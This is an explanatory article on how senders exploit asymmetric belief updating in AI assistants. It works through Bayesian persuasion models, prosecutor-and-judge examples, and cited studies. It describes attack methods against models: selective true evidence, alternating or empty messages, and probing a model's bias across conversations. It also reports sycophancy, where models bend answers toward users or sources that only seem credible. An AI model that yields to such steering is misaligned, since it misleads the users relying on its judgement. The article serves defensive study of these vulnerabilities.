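# How adversaries can exploit asymmetric belief updating to steer AI assistants

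## Belief updating in AI assistants and the sender who exploits it

Belief updating is the revision of a probability in light of new evidence. AI assistants do something similar whenever they take in new text. An assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Its answers depend partly on what the model learned in training and partly on its context, the text it is currently given, such as the user's messages, web pages and the output of other programs. New text can change an answer, and often should, since an assistant that ignored every correction would be of little use. But this gives whoever supplies the text some influence over the answer. If the model also misjudges evidence in a consistent way, a supplier who knows about the error can choose text that exploits it.

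The sender is the party who chooses the evidence. The receiver, here usually the model, updates on that evidence and then answers or acts.

### Bayes' rule and the ways of missing it

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for judging whether a receiver weighs evidence correctly. It starts from a prior, the probability the receiver gives a claim before seeing the evidence. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. The result is the posterior, the probability the receiver should give the claim after seeing the evidence.

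Suppose a model must choose between two answers, A and B, and is 80% sure of B. It then learns that an adviser who is right 70% of the time has picked A. If B is true, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is true, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. So:

P(B, given that the adviser says A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

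The model's confidence should fall from 80% to 63%, and it should keep its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested models in this situation by asking them about the latitude of cities and giving them advice attributed to an invented second model. It then compared the models' updates with this calculation.

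The same calculation is easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, updating on evidence means adding the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead of multiplying by the ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Confidence of 80% is 1.39 in log-odds. The adviser's vote for A has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7 and adds −0.85, which leaves 0.54, or 63%. A vote for B would have added 0.85 and raised confidence to 90%.

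The correct fall is 17 percentage points and the correct rise is only 10, although the two pieces of evidence are equally strong. Detecting bias therefore requires comparing each change with the Bayesian update, not just comparing falls with rises.

A receiver underreacts if its posterior lies between the prior and the correct posterior, and overreacts if it goes past the correct posterior. In the example, stopping at 70% is underreaction and dropping to 50% is overreaction. A simple way to write both errors is to put a weight in front of the evidence:

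new log-odds = old log-odds + weight × log of the likelihood ratio

A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, a larger weight produces overreaction, and a smaller one produces underreaction. In asymmetric updating, evidence against the current answer gets a different weight from equally strong evidence for it. If a receiver gives opposing evidence a weight of 2 and supporting evidence a weight of 1, supporting advice still takes it from 80% to 90%, but opposing advice now takes it from 80% to 42%, and it changes its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found an asymmetry in this direction, with confidence moving about two and a half times as far as it should after opposing advice and roughly the right distance after supporting advice.

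Overreacting to a signal is in one respect worse than underreacting, because it can leave a decision maker worse off than if they had never seen the signal. An underreactor at worst misses a change that was called for. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) gives the example of a decision maker who starts with a belief of 1/2 and should abandon the status quo only if that belief rises above 3/5. A favourable signal warrants a move to 9/16, which is too low to act on, but the overreactor moves to 5/8 and abandons the status quo.

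### What no plan of evidence can do to a correct updater

Before the adviser speaks, the model in the example can calculate its expected belief. It has a 0.38 probability of hearing A, which would leave it at 63%, and a 0.62 probability of hearing B, which would take it to 90%. The average is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.90 = 0.80, the same as its starting belief. A correct updater's expected posterior equals its prior for any evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) note in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian therefore has at most a 5% chance of moving from 5% to 100%. If a sender's plan sometimes produces a big shift towards the sender's goal, it must at other times produce a shift away from it, and the shifts cancel on average.

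The property has three limits. First, it fixes the average posterior but not the spread, so a sender can still arrange for the posterior to cross a threshold for action more often, as the theory of Bayesian persuasion describes. Second, the average is calculated with the receiver's own probabilities, and a sender with a different prior will compute a different average. According to *Information Validates the Prior*, such a sender expects more informative evidence to pull the receiver towards the sender's own prior. Third, the receiver must know how the evidence reached it. If a sender consults ten advisers and passes on only the three who said A, a receiver who treats those three as a fair sample misapplies Bayes' rule because it does not account for the selection.

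By the same calculation, the asymmetric receiver ends at 42% with probability 0.38 and at 90% with probability 0.62, so its average confidence is 72%, eight points lower than where it started. The sender can cause this drop without lying, just by arranging for an honest adviser of known quality to speak. The asymmetry matters for manipulation because the receiver's upward and downward updates don't cancel on average, so mere exposure to evidence pushes its confidence in one direction.

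Augenblick and Rabin also turned the property into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right beliefs were. For a Bayesian, the expected movement of belief (the sum of squared changes) equals the expected gain in certainty. Someone whose beliefs keep shifting without becoming more certain is probably overreacting or forgetting earlier evidence. People do this as well as machines. In a large panel of human forecasters, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the gain in certainty could justify.

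### What a belief is when the receiver is a model

All of this assumes that a model has a probability to update. Researchers mostly avoid asking what goes on inside the model and read its beliefs from its outputs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) calls the probabilities it elicits behavioural commitments and makes no claim about inner states. Researchers commonly read beliefs from outputs in four ways.

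One way to measure a model's confidence is to read its answer-token probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of one. Kumaran and colleagues took the probabilities of "a" and "b" at the point where the answer begins, then rescaled them so that confidence matched accuracy. This requires access to the probabilities, which they did not have for OpenAI's o1-preview. Researchers can measure stated confidence without that access by asking the model for a percentage or a choice among phrases, like the ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). A cruder measure is the answer itself and whether it changes. Researchers can also look at what the model does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues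 (2025) gave models tasks in which each available tool implied a stance, assuming that someone who favours veganism, for example, should book the vegan restaurant.

These readings can disagree. In the debates that Geng and colleagues staged between models, GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its behaviour (54.7% of cases against 40.6%), while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often (40.0% against 24.9%). The readings differ partly because each depends on how it is taken. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held a model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four question sets, the average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether token probability or stated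 confidence is the better reading. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a literature in which stated confidence is less reliable and tends to be too high, whereas Atwell and colleagues chose stated probabilities because of evidence that they match accuracy better than token probabilities do.

Stated confidence is also a flawed measure of asymmetry because models asked for a single number tend to answer near 0 or 100. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that a model that starts at 100% cannot move up when supporting evidence arrives. An experimenter could mistake that ceiling for real indifference to support.

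Still, the word "belief" describes something measurable in the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, one hidden number per case could predict outputs the researchers had held back, and a single stated probability captured over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent, and often required more certainty before acting when the same decision was framed as a bet. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that models' decisions in diagnosis tasks carried information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small in the strongest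 models. For strong models, then, a stated probability is a reasonably good measure of belief, provided the question is worded the same way before and after the model sees the evidence.

A model's confidence does not measure how firmly it holds an estimate. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but the next toss should move the first estimate far more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. A Bayesian would treat the two as the same evidence. Measured by how far later tosses moved the models, the record was worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary 9 to 151. So a sender who learns how confident a model is still doesn't know how hard it will be to change its estimate.

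### Who the sender is

The most obvious sender is the user, who controls nearly everything, including what each message says and leaves out, the order, and how often a point is repeated. Most importantly, the user sees each reply and can stop once the assistant gives the desired answer. Another AI agent, such as one negotiating with the assistant or working with it on a shared task, has much the same control over its own messages but may not control what else enters the context. Someone who writes a web page that the assistant retrieves has less control. They write once, without knowing the assistant's current answer, and cannot react to it, but they can still choose which facts to include, arrange them, and publish them again elsewhere. This can be enough to change a model's stated positions. When Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts without anyone arguing with them,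 Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading the opposing side.

Senders also differ in their goals. Some want the model to give a false answer. Others, such as a seller, may be satisfied with a bad recommendation, which need not include any false statements. Still others want the model to help with something it would normally refuse, and it is an open question whether a refusal behaves like a belief.

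Two established terms, sycophancy and jailbreak, overlap with this threat. Sycophancy is when a model accommodates what the user seems to believe or want at the expense of sound judgement, which can happen without an adversary. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and it can work without offering anything that resembles evidence.

### Too much weight, or trust in the wrong source

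A sender can exploit two different failures. The receiver may give evidence more weight than its reliability warrants, or it may misjudge how reliable the evidence is. In the earlier example of the adviser with a 70% record, a model whose confidence falls to 42% has overweighted the advice if the record is genuine. If the record is invented and the adviser is no better than a coin flip, a model that falls to 63% has updated correctly on the record it was given, but the false record has still lowered its confidence by 17 points. Checking the adviser's credentials would have helped in that case, but a better updating rule would not have.

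A changed answer is not enough to tell these apart, or even to show that anything went wrong. If the model starts at 60% instead of 80%, one opposing vote from the adviser who really is right 70% of the time should lower its confidence to 39%, so it ought to switch. The size of the change is not enough either. A model that drops from 80% to 42% might be giving the advice double weight, or it might be applying Bayes' rule correctly while believing that the adviser is right 84% of the time.

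Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the point a formal basis. Their receiver gives probability τ to the source working as described and 1−τ to its working in some other way, and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. With τ at one half and a coin flip as the alternative, the 70% adviser becomes in effect a 60% adviser, and the model should stop at 73%. An observer who took the 70% at face value would record underreaction. There is a way to tell the cases apart in principle. If one makes a message rarer while keeping its likelihood ratio the same, a receiver who merely misweights evidence will not care, whereas a receiver with doubts may, as when an unexpected request for money from a colleague looks like a scam because it is so unexpected. (The theorem needs at least four possible states of the world, so it does not apply directly to two-option questions.)

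In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how four frontier models respond to the same claim from different sources. They took questions the models had answered correctly, added an endorsement of a wrong answer, and attributed it to the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a lookup tool. Credible sources moved the models far more than the user did, and the effect grew with the source's stated accuracy. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply. Much apparent flattery therefore looks like ordinary updating on a claim. When a model follows a source described as highly accurate, its only mistake may be believing that description. The paper uses Bayes' rule as a standard for judging the models, not as a description of how they update, since nobody knows a source's exact reliability outside the laboratory.

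Their comparison also shows that counting changed answers doesn't separate warranted updates from unwarranted ones. When half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look much safer. But Opus also accepted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, against 98% for Sonnet. *Pander Score* (2026) has the same problem. It measures sycophancy by how far a model's expressed confidence follows the user's stance, but some of that shift may be warranted because a user's opinion is a form of evidence. Atwell and colleagues address this by adding a condition in which an unnamed third party holds the same opinion, so that only the extra shift for the user counts as sycophancy. They also ask the model how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. A posterior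 that shifts further than these estimates justify suggests that the model is overweighting the evidence. If the estimates themselves overstate the strength of the evidence, that suggests misplaced trust.

Models can misplace their trust. Jhang cites a large test in which they told reliable sources from unreliable ones at close to chance. But misplaced trust alone does not produce the asymmetry, because a model that thought the adviser was 84% accurate rather than 70% would also overreact to agreement, going from 80% to 96% confidence instead of 90%. Doubt about the source, at least in its usual form, does not produce the asymmetry either. Noor and Yang derive a kind of confirmation bias from incomplete trust, in which the receiver discounts news that contradicts its view, but the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested erred in the opposite direction.

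## Optimal signalling in a single message

A sender cannot change the average belief of a receiver who updates correctly, but can spread the posteriors so that they cross the receiver's threshold for action more often. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) worked out which spread serves the sender best. Because a sender can gain a good deal even from a receiver who makes no mistakes, their result is the baseline for measuring how much more the sender gains when the receiver is biased.

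### Persuading a judge who updates correctly

Bayesian persuasion is the theory of which signalling scheme, a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state of the world, is best for a sender. The sender and receiver share a prior over the unknown state, and the sender commits to a scheme before it produces a message. The receiver knows the scheme, updates on the message by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that then looks best.

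In the main example, a judge wants correct verdicts and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for instance by choosing which forensic tests to run, but must report the full outcome. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the guilty 30% if the investigation always uncovered the truth.

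The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" report, and the other 40 get an "innocent" report. A "guilty" report therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent and knowing exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

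To find such schemes, Kamenica and Gentzkow search through posteriors instead of messages. They prove that a sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, with no other restriction. The scheme then follows from the posteriors:

P(message, given the state) = P(state, given the message) × P(message) / prior probability of the state

For a "guilty" report about an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

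A graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief shows which posteriors to choose. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there up. If a scheme produces two posteriors, the sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best possible payoff at each prior is therefore the height of the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. Economists call drawing this curve concavification. The prosecutor's curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the best possible payoff at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

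Under the prosecutor's best scheme, the judge acquits only when certain of innocence and convicts on evidence that barely reaches the threshold. Stronger evidence of guilt would produce no extra convictions, and the prosecutor would have to mix fewer innocent defendants in with the guilty.

The prosecutor gains only because the payoff jumps at the level of belief where the judge convicts. If the payoff rose in proportion to the judge's belief, no signalling scheme would do better than silence. So a sender can't raise a correct updater's confidence on average, but it can still benefit when it wants a yes instead of a no, such as a purchase or a recommendation.

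### Receivers who distort the evidence

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that the same method works for many receivers who update wrongly. It describes the receiver's error with a distortion function, which turns the correct posterior into the one the receiver actually holds. The correct posteriors must still average to the prior, however the receiver updates. The only change is that the sender plots, at each correct posterior, the payoff from the action the receiver takes at the distorted posterior. Concavifying this value function gives the most the sender can get from sending a message. The sender should compare that with the payoff from staying silent, since some receivers change their minds even after a message that carries no information.

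The best-known distortion is Grether's rule, which raises the prior to the power α and the likelihood of the message to the power β. For two states, in log-odds, it reads:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β × log of the likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, α and β both equal 1. The receiver gives the prior too little weight when α is below 1, which is base-rate neglect, and too much when α is above 1. The weight on evidence in the earlier formula is β, with α fixed at 1.

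An updating rule has a distortion function only if the receiver's posterior depends solely on the prior and the relative likelihood of the message across states. Neither the message's wording nor the other messages the sender could have sent can affect the posterior. Conservative updating, where a belief moves only part of the correct distance, meets this condition, as does correct updating from a different prior. Asymmetric updating also meets it, because comparing the correct posterior with the prior is enough to tell whether evidence supports or opposes the current answer.

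Several familiar errors fall outside the class: correlation neglect, in which the receiver treats dependent reports as independent; drawing a separate conclusion from each part of a message and averaging the conclusions; and a form of confirmation bias in which the receiver sometimes misreads opposing evidence as supporting. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) and *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) extend the framework to several messages, where some further errors matter. Language models may fit the class only roughly, since the ones Li and colleagues tested weighed a record of coin tosses differently from a summary of the same tosses.

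### The prosecutor with a biased judge

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. Suppose the judge's belief moves k times as far as it should, stopping at 0 or 1 if it would otherwise go past them. The judge now convicts when

0.3 + k × (correct posterior − 0.3) ≥ 0.5

so the prosecutor needs a correct posterior of 0.3 + 0.2/k. Since the correct posteriors must average 0.3, the prosecutor can reach that level with probability 0.3 divided by the level. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, derive the same formula for values of k up to 1.

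| k | Correct posterior needed | Defendants convicted | Judge's average belief in guilt | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | Above 1 (impossible) | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 51% | 30% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 2.58 | 0.38 | 79% | 40% | 51% |

Kumaran and colleagues measured a value of 2.58 for opposing advice. At that value, the prosecutor can still secure convictions with an investigation that returns "guilty" for 71% of innocent defendants, up from 43% with a correct updater. The judge's average belief in guilt also rises from 30% to about 40%, which no scheme could achieve against a correct updater. The average rises because a "guilty" report raises the belief too far, while an "innocent" report already takes it to zero, so the judge cannot overreact in that direction to compensate.

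For the same reason, the prosecutor only needs the judge to overweight evidence against the judge's current answer, "not guilty". An "innocent" report proves innocence, so it leads to an acquittal whether the judge gives it the right weight or too much. The judge therefore convicts the same 79% whether they overweight only opposing evidence or all evidence.

The asymmetry does not help a sender who wants to make the assistant more confident in its current answer. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a product suits its user and will buy it once it is 80% sure. If the assistant updates correctly, a seller can get a purchase 75% of the time. If it overreacts to all evidence with k = 2.58, the figure rises to 89%. If it overreacts only to opposing evidence, the figure stays at 75%, because the seller's good news supports what the assistant already thinks.

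Augias and Barreto (2020), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, find that the effect of a different bias, wishful thinking, also depends on which way the sender wants to move the receiver. Their receiver leans towards outcomes it would like to be true, but suffers some psychological discomfort for straying from the correct posterior. A broker selling a risky product does better against such a receiver, while a health agency promoting a preventive treatment does worse.

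The number k differs from a weight on log-odds, although the two often give similar answers. With α = 1 and β = 2.58, Grether's rule puts the conviction rate at 80%, and with β = 0.7 it gives 51%. The answers differ for very unresponsive judges. A judge with k = 0.2 acquits even when the evidence proves guilt, whereas proof still convinces a judge with β = 0.2, and the prosecutor gets a conviction 31% of the time. No fixed factor converts one measure into the other. In the earlier example of the adviser with a 70% record, doubling the weight on log-odds moved the model's confidence about 2.2 times as far in probability.

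Overreaction can also change which kind of scheme works best. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) consider a sender who always wants the same action and has two messages available. The action is right in one state, somewhat harmful in a second and twice as harmful in a third, with probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. For a correct updater, the best scheme recommends the action always in the first state, two-thirds of the time in the second and never in the third. A receiver with β = 2 squares the likelihoods, so a one-in-three chance of a false recommendation counts as one in nine. For this receiver, the best scheme also recommends the action a third of the time in the third state, and the sender gets the action 57% of the time overall instead of 43%.

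### Who gains from the bias

The last column of the table shows how often the judge is right. A judge who updates correctly is right 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone without an investigation. The overreacting judge is right only 51% of the time and would do better to ignore the report. The judge with k = 0.7 is right 79% of the time, because a judge who is harder to convince forces the prosecutor to supply better evidence.

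De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect when a firm chooses what to reveal about a product. A customer with a moderate bias against the product can end up better off than one who updates correctly, because the firm must recommend the product only to customers it suits. If the bias is too strong, nothing will persuade the customer to buy, just as nothing persuades the judge when k is below 0.29.

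De Clippel and Zhang prove that senders do not always prefer receivers who overreact, although the prosecutor's results might suggest that they do. They rank one updating rule above another only if the sender does at least as well with it for every set of actions and every pair of payoffs. If two different rules both have one-to-one distortion functions, neither ranks above the other. Bayes' rule is in this group, so a receiver who updates correctly is neither always better nor always worse for the sender than one who uses any other rule in the group.

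In their counterexample, an employee, Abe, wants to run a new venture that is equally likely to be good or bad. He gains 1 from running a good venture and loses 2 from running a bad one. His manager will give him the job if she is fairly confident that the venture is good, but if her confidence exceeds 80%, she will choose his colleague Bob. If she updates correctly, Abe's best strategy is to bring her confidence to 80% with probability 5/8, which earns him 1/4 on average. If her beliefs move only 90% as far as they should, he can give her evidence that warrants 83% confidence without losing the job to Bob. He then runs fewer bad ventures and earns 3/10 on average. Abe benefits from her underreaction because he too cares whether the venture is good.

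A sender who cares only about the receiver's action, as the prosecutor does, never does better with a more conservative receiver. Such a sender also never does worse with a receiver who overreacts equally in both directions than with a correct updater. By sending weaker evidence, the sender can give this receiver any pattern of beliefs that a correct updater could hold. Many attackers on AI assistants are senders of this kind, since they want a particular output whatever the truth.

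### When the adversary sets the stakes

The loss from a wrong verdict is fixed, however badly the judge updates. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) study an adversary, called the principal, who can increase the loss. The principal knows the prior, the possible messages and how the receiver interprets each one, but neither chooses the evidence nor sees which message the receiver got. After the receiver updates, the principal offers one or more bets, and the receiver may decline them all without penalty.

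Their theorem separates the two kinds of error sharply. If the receiver overreacts to even one possible message, the principal can make its average loss as large as desired. If it underreacts to every message, the principal cannot make it lose on average at all. (The first half assumes that no correct posterior is a blend of the others, which with two states means two possible messages.)

Take a claim with a prior of 0.5 and a test whose two results should move it to 0.7 or 0.3. An overreacting receiver moves to 0.9 or 0.1 instead. The principal offers a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and costs 4 if it is false, which is worth taking only above a belief of 0.8. After a favourable result, the receiver calculates:

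0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5

and accepts. The true expected value is:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

The receiver declines the bet after an unfavourable result, so its average loss is 0.25. Adding a mirror-image bet against the claim, which the receiver accepts after an unfavourable result, raises its average loss to 0.5. If the principal multiplies every payoff by a thousand, the receiver makes the same choices and loses a thousand times as much.

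Now suppose the receiver underreacts and moves only to 0.6 or 0.4. To trick it into a bad bet on the claim, the principal must offer one that looks good at 0.4 but is bad at 0.3, such as a bet that pays 13 if the claim is true and costs 7 if it is false. The receiver accepts after the unfavourable result and loses 1 on average, but it also accepts after the favourable result and gains 7 on average. Any bet that fools an underreactor this way must also look attractive at the prior, so the gains after the favourable result at least cover the losses.

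Asymmetric updating is enough for exploitation because the theorem requires overreaction to only one message. The model that double-weighted opposing advice lowered its confidence in B from 80% to 42%, when it should have lowered it to 63%. The principal could offer it an even-money bet on A. The model would decline the bet before hearing advice or after supporting advice, but accept it after opposing advice, when it would give A a 58% chance instead of the correct 37%. Its average loss across both kinds of advice would be a tenth of its stake.

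For two reasons, the proof needs a principal who sets the stakes. First, the break-even point has to fall between the correct belief and the one the receiver holds. A bet that breaks even at 0.6 would attract a correct updater too, and one that breaks even at 0.95 would attract nobody, so in either case the overreaction would cause no loss. Second, only someone who can scale the payoffs can make the loss unlimited. An agent that proposes prices to an assistant authorised to spend money has some of this power. The author of a web page usually cannot set the stakes of the assistant's decision, so the theorem does not apply to that kind of attack.

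### How far real attackers fit the assumptions

Few attackers commit to a signalling scheme. A prosecutor who could report anything would say "guilty" every time, and a judge who understood this would ignore the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that without commitment, a sender whose word is the only evidence gains nothing if it cares only about the action and always prefers a higher belief. But this result assumes that the receiver understands the sender's strategy. Suppose the judge still believes that the original scheme is in force while the prosecutor says "guilty" every time. Each report raises the judge's belief in guilt to 50%, and the judge convicts everyone without misweighting any evidence. In this example, the false belief about the scheme raises the conviction rate by 40 points, about twice the 19-point increase from overreaction with k = 2.58.

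*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) applies Bayesian persuasion to ordinary dialogue by having a model persuader describe its own scheme in its message. The description does not bind the sender, so a dishonest sender benefits only if the receiver trusts the description. A weaker form of commitment can be enough. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the receiver can observe how often the sender uses each message but not whether the sender has switched messages between cases. The prosecutor values all convictions equally and so gains nothing by switching. A public record showing "guilty" reports in 60% of cases would therefore be enough to sustain the scheme, but an anonymous web page has no such record.

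Senders who cannot lie may not need commitment. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), every message must be true but may leave things out. If the only states are guilty and innocent, the prosecutor cannot win 60% of cases, because that would require convicting some innocent defendants and acquitting others in the same state. More detailed states can remove this obstacle. For example, there might be ten equally likely kinds of case, with three guilty defendants who were at the scene, three innocent defendants who were also there, and four innocent defendants who were elsewhere. The prosecutor can say "the defendant was at the scene" whenever it is true and win six cases in ten, even if the judge correctly treats silence as evidence of innocence. Someone who fills a web page with selected true facts is in much the same position.

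The sender must also know the prior. In experiments with model receivers, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that the receiver's prior strongly affected how much persuasion achieved. A user can ask the assistant how confident it is, but the author of a web page has to guess. A wrong guess can make the message fail, because the optimal scheme supplies just enough evidence to persuade. If the judge starts at 25% instead of 30%, the prosecutor's "guilty" report raises a correct updater's belief only to 44%, so the judge never convicts. Such mistakes matter less when the receiver overreacts. With k = 2.58, the same report would still convince a judge who started at 15%.

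De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who does not know the updating rule should average its modified value functions over the rules it thinks possible and then concavify as before. Suppose the prosecutor is unsure whether k is 1 or 2.58. With the weaker evidence, the prosecutor wins 79% of cases if the judge overreacts and none otherwise. With the stronger evidence, the prosecutor wins 60% either way. The prosecutor should therefore use the weaker evidence only if the probability that the judge overreacts seems to be at least 76%.

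Attackers with repeated access can learn the rule instead. *Bias Detection Via Signaling* (2024) gives a method for estimating a receiver's bias to any desired precision by adapting the signals to its responses. Pan and colleagues study how to do this while losing little persuasion. Slightly too strong evidence loses a little persuasion, but slightly too weak evidence fails completely, so their algorithm starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps. Compared with a sender who knew the bias from the start, the total loss over T rounds grows very slowly, in proportion to log log T. Their analysis covers only underreaction, but an overreacting receiver presents the same trade-off. Attackers on AI assistants also have an advantage that senders rarely have with people, because many conversations run on the same model. What an attacker learns in one conversation may carry over to the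 next if the model's bias stays stable across wordings and contexts.

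## Sequences, repetition and timing

The prosecutor in the examples so far sends the judge a single report. In a conversation, a sender can spread its evidence over many messages, repeat some of it and stop when it likes. None of this helps against a receiver who updates correctly. Each independent item of evidence adds a fixed amount to the receiver's log-odds, so the final belief depends on the total and not on the order or grouping. A single report of the final outcome would produce the same beliefs, with the same probabilities, as any series of tests the prosecutor plans. Those beliefs must still average 30%, so the best conviction rate stays at 60%.

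### Rules under which timing is irrelevant

An updating rule is divisible if it leads to the same belief whether several pieces of evidence arrive together or one at a time. *Divisible Updating* (Cripps, 2019) shows that, under a few further conditions, divisible rules are all Bayes' rule on a different scale. The receiver converts its belief to that scale, updates correctly, and converts back. For example, a receiver that gives all evidence double weight behaves as if it halved its log-odds, added the correct amount and doubled the result. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes such rules as "essentially" Bayesian.

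A receiver without a divisible updating rule can treat noise as evidence. Two equal and opposite test results together carry no information, and a receiver may rightly ignore them when they arrive as one message. If they arrive one after the other, the second update may not undo the first. Cripps points out that a long enough run of balanced results could then move the receiver's beliefs arbitrarily far.

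*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* connects this property to what a sender can gain. In its model, the sender runs one test, sees the result and then chooses a second, while the receiver updates after each and acts only at the end. The main theorem covers updating rules that respond continuously to the prior and the evidence, never map two different correct posteriors to the same belief, and ignore the prior once the evidence is conclusive. If a rule in this class is divisible, timing never affects what the sender can gain. Otherwise, there is at least one situation in which a sequence gets the sender more, or less, than a single message would.

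Grether's rule is divisible exactly when the receiver gives its prior the right weight (α = 1). The prosecutor could get the judge with β = 2.58 to convict 80% of defendants with one report, so a series of reports can't raise that share. When overreaction is uniform on the log-odds scale, the sender has no reason to split up the evidence.

### Empty messages and repeated proof

Base-rate neglect breaks divisibility because, with α below 1, the receiver shrinks its old log-odds at every update, even when the new message contains no information. Take a judge with α = 0.5 and β = 1 who starts at 30%. An empty message moves the judge to 40%, and a second to 45%, closer to the 50% the prosecutor needs. The best single report leads to convictions in 76% of cases. An empty message before the report raises this to 87%, and two raise it to 93%. With enough empty messages, the rate gets arbitrarily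 close to 100%. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* proves that the prosecutor gains from a sequence for every α between 0 and 1, whatever the value of β, but notes that a conviction rate near 100% may be a reason to doubt the updating rule over long sequences.

Underreaction can also make sequences worthwhile, if the receiver's probability estimate moves only a fixed fraction of the way to the correct value. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* considers a judge who initially believes a defendant is guilty with 25% probability, convicts at 50%, and always moves half as far as the evidence warrants. With the prosecutor's best single test, the judge convicts a third of defendants. Anyone this test clears is certainly innocent, but the judge's belief in guilt falls only to 12.5%, so the prosecutor can try again. Suppose a second test flags every guilty defendant and one in 49 innocent ones. A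 positive result would warrant a belief of 87.5%, so the judge moves halfway there, from 12.5% to 50%, and convicts. This raises the overall conviction rate from 33.3% to 34.7%. Longer series can raise it further, but never above 62.5%.

A sender can also repeat proof that helps it and stop after proof that doesn't. In another example from the same paper, the sender wants the receiver's belief in a claim to be as high as possible. The receiver starts at 50% and again moves half as far as it should after each message. No single message raises its average belief, but the sender can raise it by revealing the truth once if the claim is false and twice if it is true. The receiver then ends at 25% if the claim is false and 87.5% if it is true, an average of 56%. Further repetition takes the average towards 62.5%, and the best strategy in the paper reaches 63.5%. No strategy can take it above 75%.

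These gains depend on what the receiver treats as its prior at each step. In the examples, it starts each update from its latest belief. If it added up all the evidence correctly and applied its bias once at the end, splitting the evidence would gain the sender nothing. If the receiver in the last example pulled each new belief back towards its original prior, it would stay at 75% however often the sender repeated the proof. A language model could behave in any of these ways, because it has the whole conversation each time it replies.

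### Alternating evidence and the asymmetric receiver

The derivation below is original and describes a hypothetical receiver, not a measured model. The receiver gives evidence against the answer it currently favours a weight of 2 and evidence for that answer a weight of 1. It starts 90% sure of answer A, or 2.20 in log-odds. A sender then presents genuine, independent pieces of evidence of equal strength, alternately against A and for A. Each piece should move the log-odds by 0.5.

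A correct updater drops to 85% after each opposing item and returns to 90% after the supporting item that follows. The asymmetric receiver loses 1.0 and regains only 0.5, so each pair costs it 0.5. After the fourth opposing item its log-odds are:

2.20 − 4 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 = −0.30

That is a belief of 42%, so the receiver has switched to B. The last column of the table shows a variant in which the receiver gives double weight to evidence against its first answer, even after changing its mind.

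| Items seen | Last item | Correct updater | Double weight against current answer | Double weight against first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
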